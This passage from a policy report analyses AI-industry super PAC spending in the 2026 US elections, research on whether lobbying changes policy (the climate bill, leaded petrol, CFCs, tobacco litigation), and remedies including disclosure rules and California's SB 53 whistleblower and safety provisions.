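
The later counts put spending against Bores at about $8 million, but they differ on spending for him. Fortune's $19 million in support includes money from outside Public First, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists some of the sources. By early June, a super PAC called You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent $1.9 million for Bores, and a smaller committee had spent about $580,000. Sledge and Stan both describe the same two networks, but their figures still differ by nearly $2 million. Fortune's $27 million is the most useful total because it includes everyone who joined the fight over AI rules and leaves out other technology interests.

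The result was not a clear win for either side. Leading the Future kept its target, Bores, out of Congress, but Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours AI regulation, says the attacks helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before they began. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes him as saying the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes" of winning.

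In March, after nearly $2 million of attack ads, the two sides' polls disagreed about how Bores was doing. A Public First poll put him in the lead with 20 percent, while a Leading the Future poll put him at 11 percent, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Each side had a reason to publish its number. Bores later benefited from $19 million in friendly spending, so his rise could be due to his supporters' ads, anger at the attacks, or both. The primary is therefore weak evidence that highly visible spending backfires. It does show that a threat of attack spending is less effective when someone else will pay to defend the target.

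### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures Stan takes from Molly White's tracker. More than a quarter went to the Bores race. The two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries, where spending can have more effect because few people vote and a candidate may be little known.

After June the AI groups became more cautious. Just before the election, Sledge compared spending records with independent race ratings and found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in general elections, mostly on safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. That would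 explain the caution, but a super PAC that wants grateful legislators and a good success rate has reason to prefer safe seats in any year.

The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican, Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. As Culpepper's argument would predict, Andrews turned a subject Graham would rather have avoided into a memorable insult.

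Other results that White lists suggest that party mattered more than AI money:

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for the Republican, from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for the Republican, from the same group | Democrat |
| North Carolina District 1 | $509,000 for the Republican in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | Democrat |
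| Alabama District 2 | $960,000 for the Republican in his primary, from Public First | Democrat |
| Colorado District 8 | $600,000 against the Republican, from Public First | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for the Republican in his primary, from Public First | Republican |

Public First got the result it wanted in Colorado, but the Republican it had helped in Alabama also lost. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night, and candidates of either party had no good reason to credit an AI super PAC for the outcome.

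### Did the money fail?

In October, a month before the midterms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that AI companies' spending on the elections was clearly not working. According to a Russian translation of the interview, ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), he doubted that political money would make people like AI more, and thought the industry had to deal with the problems that worried them. Altman is not a neutral judge, because he was distancing OpenAI from Leading the Future, a super PAC that the company's president had helped to fund. He was also judging the spending by public opinion, whereas Leading the Future was trying to choose legislators and influence how they vote, which it could do even if the public went on disliking the industry.

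The spending did fail, though, as an attempt to win contested seats. In the South Carolina race, its biggest general-election test, the side it backed lost. The attack on Bores replaced one supporter of the RAISE Act with another. Candidates also found that they could campaign against the money. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop his AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs during his campaign and won a seat in the state senate.

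Deterrence would not appear in these results. Suppose 100 legislators each have a 20 percent chance of sponsoring a strict AI bill, and seeing $8 million in attack ads lowers that chance to 15 percent. The expected number of sponsors falls from 20 to 15, even if no election result changes. The crypto industry's experience makes this plausible. In July 2025, eight months after Brown's defeat, Congress passed a law on digital currencies backed by assets such as dollars, with the votes of 18 Democratic senators. But President Trump also supported the law and some Democrats thought it was good policy, so the votes don't prove that fear influenced the senators.

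The evidence that election spending deters legislators from regulating AI is even weaker. Lasher and Fiefia were not deterred, but we are more likely to hear about cases like theirs, because legislators who quietly drop a bill seldom announce it. The money spent on safe seats may matter more. It could not change who won, but it gave many members of the new Congress a reason to take a call from Leading the Future. In Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, interest groups get most of their return from helping friendly legislators, and this kind of influence attracts very little attention.

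One election is too little evidence to judge how well the model works, as Brown's two campaigns show. Crypto groups opposed him in 2024 and he lost. In 2026 they spent over 50% more and he won. The biggest difference was the national mood, which favoured Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2026. The AI groups have been through only one election, in a year that favoured Democrats. Leading the Future finished that year with just over $20 million in the bank, and the new Congress will take up preemption well before the next election.

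## How to tell whether a campaign changed policy

Judging whether a campaign changed policy requires comparing what happened with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the campaign. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. We can't rerun the 2026 elections without the super PACs' money, for example, to see what would have changed. If a bill fails after an industry spends $50 million against it, the industry may have killed a bill that was going to pass, or it may have wasted its money on one that was going to fail anyway.

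### Why success rates mislead

Industries spend the most where they might lose. Suppose legislators consider 100 bills that would burden an industry. Fifty have a 10 percent chance of passing, so the industry ignores them, and five pass. The other fifty have a 60 percent chance, so the industry campaigns against them and lowers their chance to 40 percent. Twenty pass instead of 30. The campaigns stopped ten bills, but someone who compared the two groups would find that the bills the industry fought passed four times as often as the ones it ignored.

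Sponsors also have reasons to exaggerate a campaign's effect. A lobbyist who admits that a bill would have failed without the campaign gives the client little reason to renew the contract. The sponsor's opponents may exaggerate the effect too, because a powerful enemy helps them raise money.

Writers pick the cases in which money seems to have worked. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues complain in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) that much of what people believe about lobbying comes from "captivating examples" that are not typical. *Does Money Buy Power?* (2007), an earlier paper by the same team (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues), describes a failed campaign of the kind such writers leave out. In 1999 telephone companies set out to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. They had money, a former White House counsel as their lobbyist, nearly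 100 allied groups and no organised opposition. The House of Representatives passed their bill with only two votes against. The Senate had other priorities and ran out of time, and by the next session the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut was gone.

### What can stand in for the counterfactual

The best way to tell whether a campaign changed policy is to compare it with a similar case that had no campaign. Occasionally such a comparison arises by chance. For example, a waiting list affected which year federal judges took Henry Manne's economics course, so researchers could compare judges who had taken it with those who had not yet done so. Researchers can also compare neighbouring states, but a sponsor may have chosen to campaign in one state because a rule was already likely there. Officials' papers may show what they planned to do before the campaign reached them, though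 officials don't always write down their real reasons.

Researchers can also use a forecast made before the outcome, especially by people who would lose money if they were wrong. The forecast will usually reflect the campaign along with other influences, so researchers still have to separate the campaign's effect from theirs.

### The 2009 climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped most US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it in June 2009, but the Senate gave up on a similar bill in July 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the legislation, about 14 percent of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

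The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) estimated how much this lobbying changed the bill's chances. They first had to work out which companies stood to gain or lose, without trusting what the companies said. They used a contract on the betting website Intrade that paid out if such a law passed by the end of 2010. If a contract that pays $1 costs 40 cents, bettors on average think the chance is about 40 percent. Meng had set out the method in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (2014). In simplified form, his equation is:

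*r<sub>it</sub>* = *γ<sub>i</sub>*Δ*θ<sub>t</sub>* + *m<sub>it</sub>* + *ε<sub>it</sub>*

*r<sub>it</sub>* is the return on company *i*'s shares over two days, and Δ*θ<sub>t</sub>* is the change in the bill's chance of passing according to the betting price. *m<sub>it</sub>* is the return expected from ordinary market movements, *γ<sub>i</sub>* is the effect on the company's value if the bill became law, and *ε<sub>it</sub>* is everything else. Suppose the bill's chance rises from 40 to 50 percent and a company's shares fall by 0.3 percent more than the market explains. If a rise of 10 percentage points lowers the company's value by 0.3 percent, the law itself would lower it by 3 percent, or $600 million for a company worth $20 billion.

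Meng and Rode then compared each company's stake with its spending and found that companies with more at stake spent more. The expected winners, which included General Electric, outspent the expected losers, but the losers' lobbying appeared to be more effective. To estimate how lobbying changed the bill's chance of passing, Meng and Rode modelled lobbying as a contest in which each company spends money to move the odds in its favour. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* puts that chance at 55 percent without the lobbying and 42 percent with it.

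Earlier research had valued the harm from the bill's failure at $467 billion worldwide, as Gabbatiss (2019) explains in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*. The expected damage from lobbying is therefore:

(0.55 − 0.42) × $467 billion ≈ $60 billion

This is an average over possible outcomes. Either the lobbying caused the bill to fail, and the whole $467 billion followed from it, or the bill would have failed anyway. In 100 reruns of history, the bill would fail 58 times with the lobbying and 45 times without it. If the lobbying never rescued a bill that would otherwise have failed, it explains 13 of the 58 failures, or 22 percent. So on Meng and Rode's figures, the bill would probably have failed anyway. Meng lists other common explanations for the failure, including the Democrats' loss of the Senate seats they needed to overcome a filibuster and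 President Obama's decision to put health care first.

### How far to trust the $60 billion

Only 143 people traded the contract on the betting market, for a total of $190,000, and one of them bought 38 percent of all the contracts sold. Meng checked whether the two largest traders had distorted his estimates of companies' gains and losses, and got similar results from the days when neither traded.

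The inference from stakes in the bill to influence over it is weaker. Nobody observed the bill's chances without lobbying, so the 55 percent comes entirely from the model. Its result depends on the finding that losers lobbied more effectively, because otherwise the winners' larger spending might have helped the bill. But in his 2014 paper, Meng found no statistically significant difference between winners' and losers' returns from lobbying. An earlier version of the joint study, summarised on Rode's web page, put the effect at up to 12 percentage points and the damage at $45 billion. The two probability estimates are close, but the same researchers produced both using the same basic approach.

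The $467 billion figure has its own problems. Meng describes the $60 billion as expected climate damage, so a full accounting would subtract the cost of cutting the emissions. The calculation also treats the bill's emission cuts as lost, although Obama turned to Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules as a substitute.

The biggest limitation for judging influence campaigns is that Meng and Rode measured only disclosed lobbying by publicly traded companies. By 2009 the fossil-fuel industry had spent two decades disputing climate science and funding think tanks. If that work made senators more doubtful about climate policy, it had already lowered the bill's chances to 55 percent before the lobbying in the study began.

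### Ninety-eight issues chosen at random

Baumgartner and colleagues sampled issues rather than choosing famous cases. They picked organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, with the most active ones most likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates paid to social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

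They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side" and checked how often the side with more of each resource won.

| Resource | Issues on which the side with more of it won |
|---|---|
| Mid-level allies in government, such as committee leaders | 56% |
| Members | 53% |
| Lobbying spending | 52% |
| Business assets | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 47% |
| High-level allies in government, such as the White House | 45% |

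None of these results is statistically distinguishable from a coin toss. One reason is that when a well-funded side pushes for change, others who would lose from it tend to start spending too. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. Another reason is that rich and poor groups often form alliances, as the telephone companies did with consumer groups, so they win or lose together.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources mattered more once they took the opponents' resources into account. They compared sides that had far more resources than their opponents (the 80th percentile) with sides that had fewer (the 20th). Over two years, the advantage raised the chance of success from 76 to 94 percent for sides defending existing policy and from 17 to 32 percent for sides seeking change. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and no longer measurable for those seeking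 change. The administration's position mattered more than resources. A side defending existing policy had an 88 percent chance of success when the administration was not pushing for change and a 29 percent chance when it was.

The sample has gaps in areas where much influence campaigning happens. It probably includes too few court cases and technical agency rules, because the lobbyists interviewed rarely handled them. It also excludes any rule so far from the agenda that nobody was lobbying about it.

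### Why both studies can be right

The two studies found effects of similar size, although one attributes $60 billion of damage to lobbying and the other finds that the richer side wins about half the time. Meng and Rode estimate an effect of 13 percentage points, and in the other study a large advantage in resources made a difference of 15 to 18 points. An effect of that size is easy to miss when both sides spend heavily and many other things affect the result.

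Existing policy also has an advantage. After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages. For example, a bill with a 90 percent chance of passing each of five stages would have a 59 percent chance overall. Opponents who cut its chance at one stage to 60 percent would reduce the overall chance to 39 percent, while supporters who made one stage certain would raise it only to 66 percent. This could explain why spending by the climate bill's opponents had more effect than spending by its supporters. Meng and Rode suggest other explanations, such as a better ability to organise, and say they can't tell from their data which is right.

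Existing policy may itself be the result of earlier lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of US student loans, which at the time came largely from private banks with a government guarantee. The banks took the profit and almost none of the risk, and they only had to prevent change to keep that arrangement. An industry that the law does not yet regulate also wins if nothing changes. A study that begins after an industry has won will record a stalemate, even if money helped produce the original victory.

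### Leaded petrol

Some industries have lost despite this advantage. US refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run better. Workers who made the additive died, and some cities and states banned leaded petrol in the mid-1920s, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*. But in 1926 the US Public Health Service saw no immediate threat from the diluted additive, and within a few years nearly all petrol contained it.

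The additive's makers lost control of the market when carmakers needed lead-free fuel. In 1970 Congress passed the Clean Air Act, and General Motors agreed to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes but stop working if the fuel contains lead. According to a timeline in The Nation, the company wanted to prevent a law restricting the petrol engine itself. General Motors had helped create the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, but gave up its stake in 1962.

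In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Ethyl challenged the agency in court and lost. The industry tried to reverse the reductions in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund (*Our impact*, 2011). The EPA tightened the limits in 1985 and 1986, and in 1990 Congress required refiners to remove the last of the lead by 1996 (Cry Wolf Project, *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*). By 2000, Americans' average blood lead level had fallen by more than 75 percent (Type Investigations, 2000).

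### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that these gases were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research and warned that the industries involved employed 200,000 Americans. It lost the fight over spray cans, where consumers were already turning against CFCs. In 1980 the EPA proposed wider restrictions, and DuPont helped organise a new trade association to oppose them.

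No wider limits followed for years, but Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, give reasons to doubt that the association prevented them. Public interest had faded once CFCs were gone from spray cans, the National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimates of ozone loss, and the new Reagan administration disliked the idea of more regulation. They conclude that the industry no longer needed a lobbying group to prevent new rules.

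In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1986 DuPont called for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. The company still denied any immediate danger and said the main scientific questions could take decades to resolve. It had used that uncertainty as a reason to wait, but now concluded that it would be "prudent to limit world-wide emissions". In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required large cuts, and in March 1988 DuPont decided to stop making CFCs.

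DuPont changed sides partly because its own researchers had concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer, but it also had a financial reason. CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face less competition, because they were harder to make. Customers had no reason to buy them while cheap CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed regulation to create the market. It also expected strict US rules if it did nothing, and an international agreement would bind its foreign competitors too. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s, which contradicts the popular explanation that they were about to expire.

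In both cases a substitute existed, the government was ready to act, and a powerful company stood to gain from the rule or needed it. Cigarette makers had no comparable product to sell if people stopped smoking. Ethyl was in much the same position and kept fighting, but the carmakers no longer shared its interests.

These conditions may help, but they don't guarantee a rule. The climate bill had wealthy corporate supporters and still failed. Meng and Rode calculate that giving more free emission permits to the companies that lobbied against it would have improved its chances by making them less eager to fight it. Leaded petrol and CFCs are well known as cases where industry lost, so they aren't a random sample, and neither are the famous industry victories.

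### What delay is worth

A campaign that eventually fails to prevent regulation may still have been a good investment. Suppose a firm earns $1 billion a year from an unregulated product, and regulation would end that profit for good. At the end of each year, the government has a 20 percent chance of regulating the product. A campaign costing $50 million a year lowers that chance to 15 percent. If the yearly chance is *p*, the firm can expect 1/*p* years of profit, so the campaign raises the expected number of years from 5 to about 6.7.

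| | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of regulation | 20% | 15% |
| Expected years of profit | 5 | 6.67 |
| Expected profit before campaign costs | $5 billion | $6.67 billion |
| Expected cost of the campaign | – | $0.33 billion |
| Expected profit after campaign costs | $5 billion | $6.33 billion |
| Chance of regulation within 20 years | 99% | 96% |

The firm gains $1.33 billion, although regulation is almost certain to come within twenty years with or without the campaign. A historian would probably say the campaign failed, but the public would live with the product's harms for an extra year and eight months on average.

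If the firm discounts later profits at 5 percent a year, the gain falls to about $790 million. If regulation would cost the firm only $200 million a year, the campaign would just break even, and against a milder rule it would lose money. Opponents might also respond with their own campaign and push the yearly chance of regulation back up to 20 percent. The firm would then be spending $50 million a year for no visible benefit, but it might be afraid to stop because the chance could rise further.

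With $1 billion a year at stake, the campaign pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of regulation from 20 percent to anything below 19 percent. Researchers are unlikely to detect so small a change. Even to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 20 to 15 percent with a standard statistical test, they would need about 900 years of data from industries with such a campaign and another 900 from similar industries without one. A firm can therefore have good reason to pay for a campaign even if researchers are unlikely ever to be able to show that it worked.

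## What exposed or weakened past campaigns

On 10 March 1954, two months after the cigarette companies published their Frank Statement, a factory worker with lung cancer sued R. J. Reynolds. Smokers and their families brought hundreds more cases over the next forty years without a lasting victory (Engstrom and Rabin, *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*, 2021), while the best evidence against the companies was in their own files.

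### Why smokers kept losing

The tobacco companies refused to settle because even a small payment could have brought thousands more claims. They also made each case as expensive as possible. Their lawyers questioned one smoker, Rose Cipollone, for four days and even asked whether she bit her fingernails. A jury later awarded $400,000 in her case, but an appeals court set the award aside. Her family dropped the case in 1992, after its lawyers had spent more than $500,000.

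Judges helped keep tobacco companies' documents secret by granting protective orders in almost every case. These orders barred a plaintiff's lawyers from sharing them with the public or with lawyers in similar cases, so each new plaintiff had to start again. Many jurors also blamed smokers for their own illness. The companies encouraged this by arguing that smokers had known the risk, while still disputing that smoking caused disease.

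### A leak, then the states

In 1994 someone anonymously sent Stanton Glantz, a professor at UCSF, several thousand pages from Brown & Williamson's files, including the company's studies of nicotine addiction and the health effects of smoke. Glantz gave the documents to the university library. The company sued to get them back and lost, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. Glantz recalls in *Tobacco documents* (2021) that the company also released about 4,000 pages to counter the leak, but these filled gaps in the story and made it worse for the company.

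That May, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the companies to recover what the state had spent on treating poor smokers. The companies could not blame the plaintiff for smoking, as they had in earlier cases, because the plaintiff was a state. Mississippi also hired experienced law firms that would be paid only if it won. Its legal theory was new, but judges there and in Minnesota refused to dismiss such claims. The cases then moved to discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents.

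By the summer of 1997 most states had sued the tobacco companies. The companies agreed to a national settlement worth $368.5 billion in return for protection from future class actions, but Congress did not approve it. The companies then settled separately with the four states closest to trial. Minnesota's attorney general insisted on putting millions of pages of internal company documents in depositories open to the public, which Glantz says broke with precedent.

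### The Master Settlement Agreement

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, accept limits on advertising and fund a foundation to reduce youth smoking.

The agreement, posted by the Idaho Attorney General (2018), also dissolved three industry bodies: the Tobacco Institute, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Council for Tobacco Research, which succeeded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The companies may not recreate the Council "or its function in any form". They may form new trade associations only if these have their own officers and lawyers and keep minutes of board meetings.

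The agreement closed organisations that had spread doubt, but its limits on lobbying were narrow. The companies could no longer oppose certain state and local measures against youth smoking, but they could still fight tobacco taxes. Their promise not to misrepresent the health effects of tobacco does not limit the positions they take before courts, legislatures and regulators.

The tobacco settlement did not require the states to spend the money on health, and they mostly didn't. Between 2000 and 2019, they spent 2.6 percent of their revenue from the settlement and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking and helping people quit. North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers.

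The rules on documents worked much better. The companies had to support lifting most of the protective orders and put the documents online at their own expense until 2010. UCSF built a permanent archive from them and later added files from other industries. By May 2025 it held more than 24 million documents, according to Glantz's *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* (2025).

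### Judge Kessler's judgment

The US government sued tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law best known for its use against organised crime. It wanted them to give up about $280 billion in past profits. In 2005 an appeals court ruled that the part of the law the government relied on allows only remedies that prevent future violations, according to the US Department of Justice's petition in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*.

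After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the tobacco companies had run a scheme to defraud the public for more than fifty years. She barred them from calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar", ordered them to publish corrective statements and extended their duty to release documents. She thought a national programme to help smokers quit would serve the public, but concluded that the 2005 ruling prevented her from ordering one. FindLaw reports that tobacco shares then rose to new highs.

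Kessler ruled that the companies had committed fraud, based on more than 4,000 findings of fact. An appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009, but the companies delayed the court-ordered corrective statements for years with further appeals.

| Event | Year | Years after the 1950 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of the Brown & Williamson documents | 1994 | 44 |
| Master Settlement Agreement | 1998 | 48 |
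| Kessler's judgment | 2006 | 56 |
| First corrective advertisements | 2017 | 67 |
| Corrective signs in shops | 2023 | 73 |

Such delays weaken the threat of punishment. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a $10 billion penalty due in 45 years costs a company the equivalent of about $1.1 billion today, and the executives who made the decision will have retired.

Engstrom and Rabin argue that litigation can be a "catalyst" for regulation by drawing attention to a problem, uncovering hidden information and making it easier for politicians to act against a powerful industry. The theory is plausible for tobacco, but the timing makes it hard to test. Cigarette consumption per adult had been falling since the 1960s, and the period when 38 states substantially raised cigarette taxes, 1988 to 1998, began before the leak.

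### How the companies adapted

In 2017 Philip Morris International set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World to support research and gave it close to $1 billion. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) calls the foundation a front group. It doesn't fit this report's definition of one, because the company's funding was public. A stronger objection is that a company selling new nicotine products created and paid for a body that would study smoking. The funding agreement ended in 2023, and the foundation now calls itself Global Action to End Smoking.

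Matthes and colleagues also found that Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco attended 213 scientific events between 2012 and 2021. Their representatives presented 356 posters and gave 77 talks, most often at toxicology events. The count comes from the companies' own websites, so they attended openly, but it may be too low. Presenting a poster at a conference exposes a company's research to criticism, which the Tobacco Industry Research Committee seldom sought. The risk is that attendance helps the companies regain the standing they need to influence policy.

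### Disclosing who pays

When researchers, think tanks and campaign groups disclose their funding, readers can allow for possible bias. Disclosure takes little effort and restricts no one's speech, but it is often incomplete. In the study of social media research, for example, most industry ties did not appear in the articles. Companies can also pay through third parties.

Even full disclosure of a conflict of interest may not correct the bias it causes. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*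 (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) likewise concludes that disclosure does not reduce bias and may increase it.

A laboratory experiment with coins is weak evidence about how officials read a think tank's report. But disclosure is limited in a more basic way, because it reveals who paid for a study and nothing about the studies that nobody funded, so it cannot undo industrial selection.

For AI, disclosure would be most useful where the public now knows least, such as company gifts to think tanks and to the non-profit arms of super PACs. A disclosure rule should cover groups on both sides of the regulatory debate, and an independent body should check the declarations against payment records.

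### Keeping the industry out of policymaking

British governments worked with tobacco companies for decades. A voluntary agreement in 1972 let the companies print "health hints" on packets, such as advice to leave a long stub. Warning labels did not become compulsory until 1991.

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, adopted in 2003, obliges governments under Article 5.3 to protect their public health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. The article's guidelines tell officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary, to hold those meetings openly, and to reject partnerships and voluntary agreements with it. The industry loses its chance to supply officials with free information and to shape a rule before the public sees it.

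Gilmore and colleagues call Article 5.3 essential to progress, and point out that Britain applies it more fully than most countries and has some of the most advanced tobacco policies. A government determined to reduce smoking would probably do both, so this doesn't show that excluding the industry led to the policies. Companies have also worked around the rule by using front groups and approaching ministries outside health, where officials often know little about it. The rule doesn't bind the United States, which never ratified the treaty.

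They argue that the conflict comes from a company's duty to make profits, not from its product, so governments should develop policy without the affected industry and consult it only when necessary, for example on how to carry the policy out. But vaccine makers also seek profits, so this reasoning would exclude them too. Tobacco is unusual because health officials want people to stop buying the product altogether, and few governments want that for AI.

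*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience with tobacco and other industries to call for binding rules on contact between governments and AI companies. It reports 249 instances of what it calls capture in 100 articles published around four major AI policy events. The largest groups of these instances included claims such as "regulation stifles innovation". Such a claim may be wrong or self-serving, but making it is advocacy and doesn't by itself meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

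Exclusion is also harder in AI because companies hold most of the technical knowledge. Health officials could draft a smoking ban without technical help from tobacco companies. Officials writing a testing rule for AI models may need to know which tests are feasible, and sometimes only developers know. A government could keep companies out of the drafting but require them to answer factual questions in writing, and it could publish the answers. It could also build its own expertise, as Britain has with its AI Security Institute, though the institute relies on developers for access to unreleased models.

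Article 5.3's guidelines also cover groups that work to further the tobacco industry's interests. Similar wording for AI might shut out Public First Action, which has taken money from Anthropic, as well as Leading the Future. Officials would then lose advice from both sides of the dispute over regulation.

### Research money the industry does not control

A government can tax an industry and have an independent body distribute the money for research, so that companies do not choose the questions or the scientists. In 1988, California voters approved such a tax on cigarettes, at 25 cents a packet. Part of the revenue was reserved for research on tobacco-related disease and has paid for work that no cigarette company would have funded.

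Legislators can divert public money, as they did with the settlement payments. Public money can also amplify an industry's influence, as it did in Holman and Bruner's simulation, unless the funder ignores company-funded work when deciding who qualifies for funding.

This remedy suits AI fairly well, since a 0.1 percent levy on $100 billion of annual revenue would raise $100 million a year. The law would also have to give researchers access to closed models, which funding alone would not provide. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which would help with the cost of research but not with access to companies' models.

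### Forcing companies to open their files

Of the four remedies, discovery produces the best evidence of what a company privately knew, and the tobacco litigation shows how much it can uncover. But it comes late and requires a legal claim that can survive a motion to dismiss.

The public record of tobacco companies' activities also has gaps. The companies destroyed some records, as *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* notes, and they still withhold others as confidential legal advice or trade secrets. According to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China*, far less is public about Japan Tobacco because it was not part of the Master Settlement Agreement. A company's files can also prove its intent without proving that it succeeded. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* concluded that the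 documents alone could not establish cause and effect.

### Safety disclosure and whistleblower laws for AI

Some AI laws now require companies to reveal safety information before anyone sues. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, imposes four main duties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Developers must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The largest developers must, in addition, publish a safety framework and send the office assessments of catastrophic risk.

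Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* calls the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models the closest equivalent. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 2027, so in 2026 employees there must rely on an older, more general whistleblower law.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for advanced AI | In force since January 2026 | Start in January 2027 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
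| Where safety information goes | Partly to the public, partly to the state | No AI-specific duty in 2026 | Mostly to the regulator |
| Whom whistleblower law protects | Under SB 53, employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and individual contractors | Employees, contractors and others, for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Illegal acts or a substantial danger to public health or safety | Breaches of the AI Act |

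SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Cigarette makers faced no such rule in 1954. If a developer privately accepted that a model could cause a catastrophe and told the public otherwise, California could act without waiting for a victim to sue. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

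SB 53 covers only dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee with evidence that a chatbot makes teenagers depressed would usually fall outside it, although California's general whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts. A law modeled on SB 53 would also not have protected Merrell Williams, who copied thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's documents, because he was a paralegal at an outside law firm. The European rules do cover contractors' staff, but they don't override the confidentiality of legal advice.

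Developers also write their own frameworks and may leave out trade secrets. The incident reports and risk assessments sent to the state are exempt from its public records law, so outsiders will see much less than the tobacco archive contains. The risk assessments may matter most as evidence in a later lawsuit.

### What AI lawsuits have released

Courts have already made some AI companies' internal documents public. In January 2025, a judge in a copyright case against Meta unsealed messages in which employees worried about downloading pirated books to train the company's models. Emails between OpenAI's founders have become public through Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its non-profit structure, and private notes by Greg Brockman followed in January 2026.

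Those documents show that legal discovery can reach AI developers. They mostly concern copyright and the control of a company, though, and are not evidence of manufactured doubt.

Lawsuits over injuries to users are more likely to produce that kind of evidence. Many will settle before they do, as the Florida mother's case against Character.AI and Google did in January 2026, and a family that needs the money has little reason to delay a settlement to get documents released. State attorneys general are in a better position to insist on their release. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, and any settlement could require the company to publish its files, as Minnesota required of the cigarette makers.

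## Organised campaigns for stricter regulation

Some efforts to win stricter rules are influence campaigns from the start, while others begin with one person and grow into campaigns later.

### Ralph Nader and the 1966 car safety law

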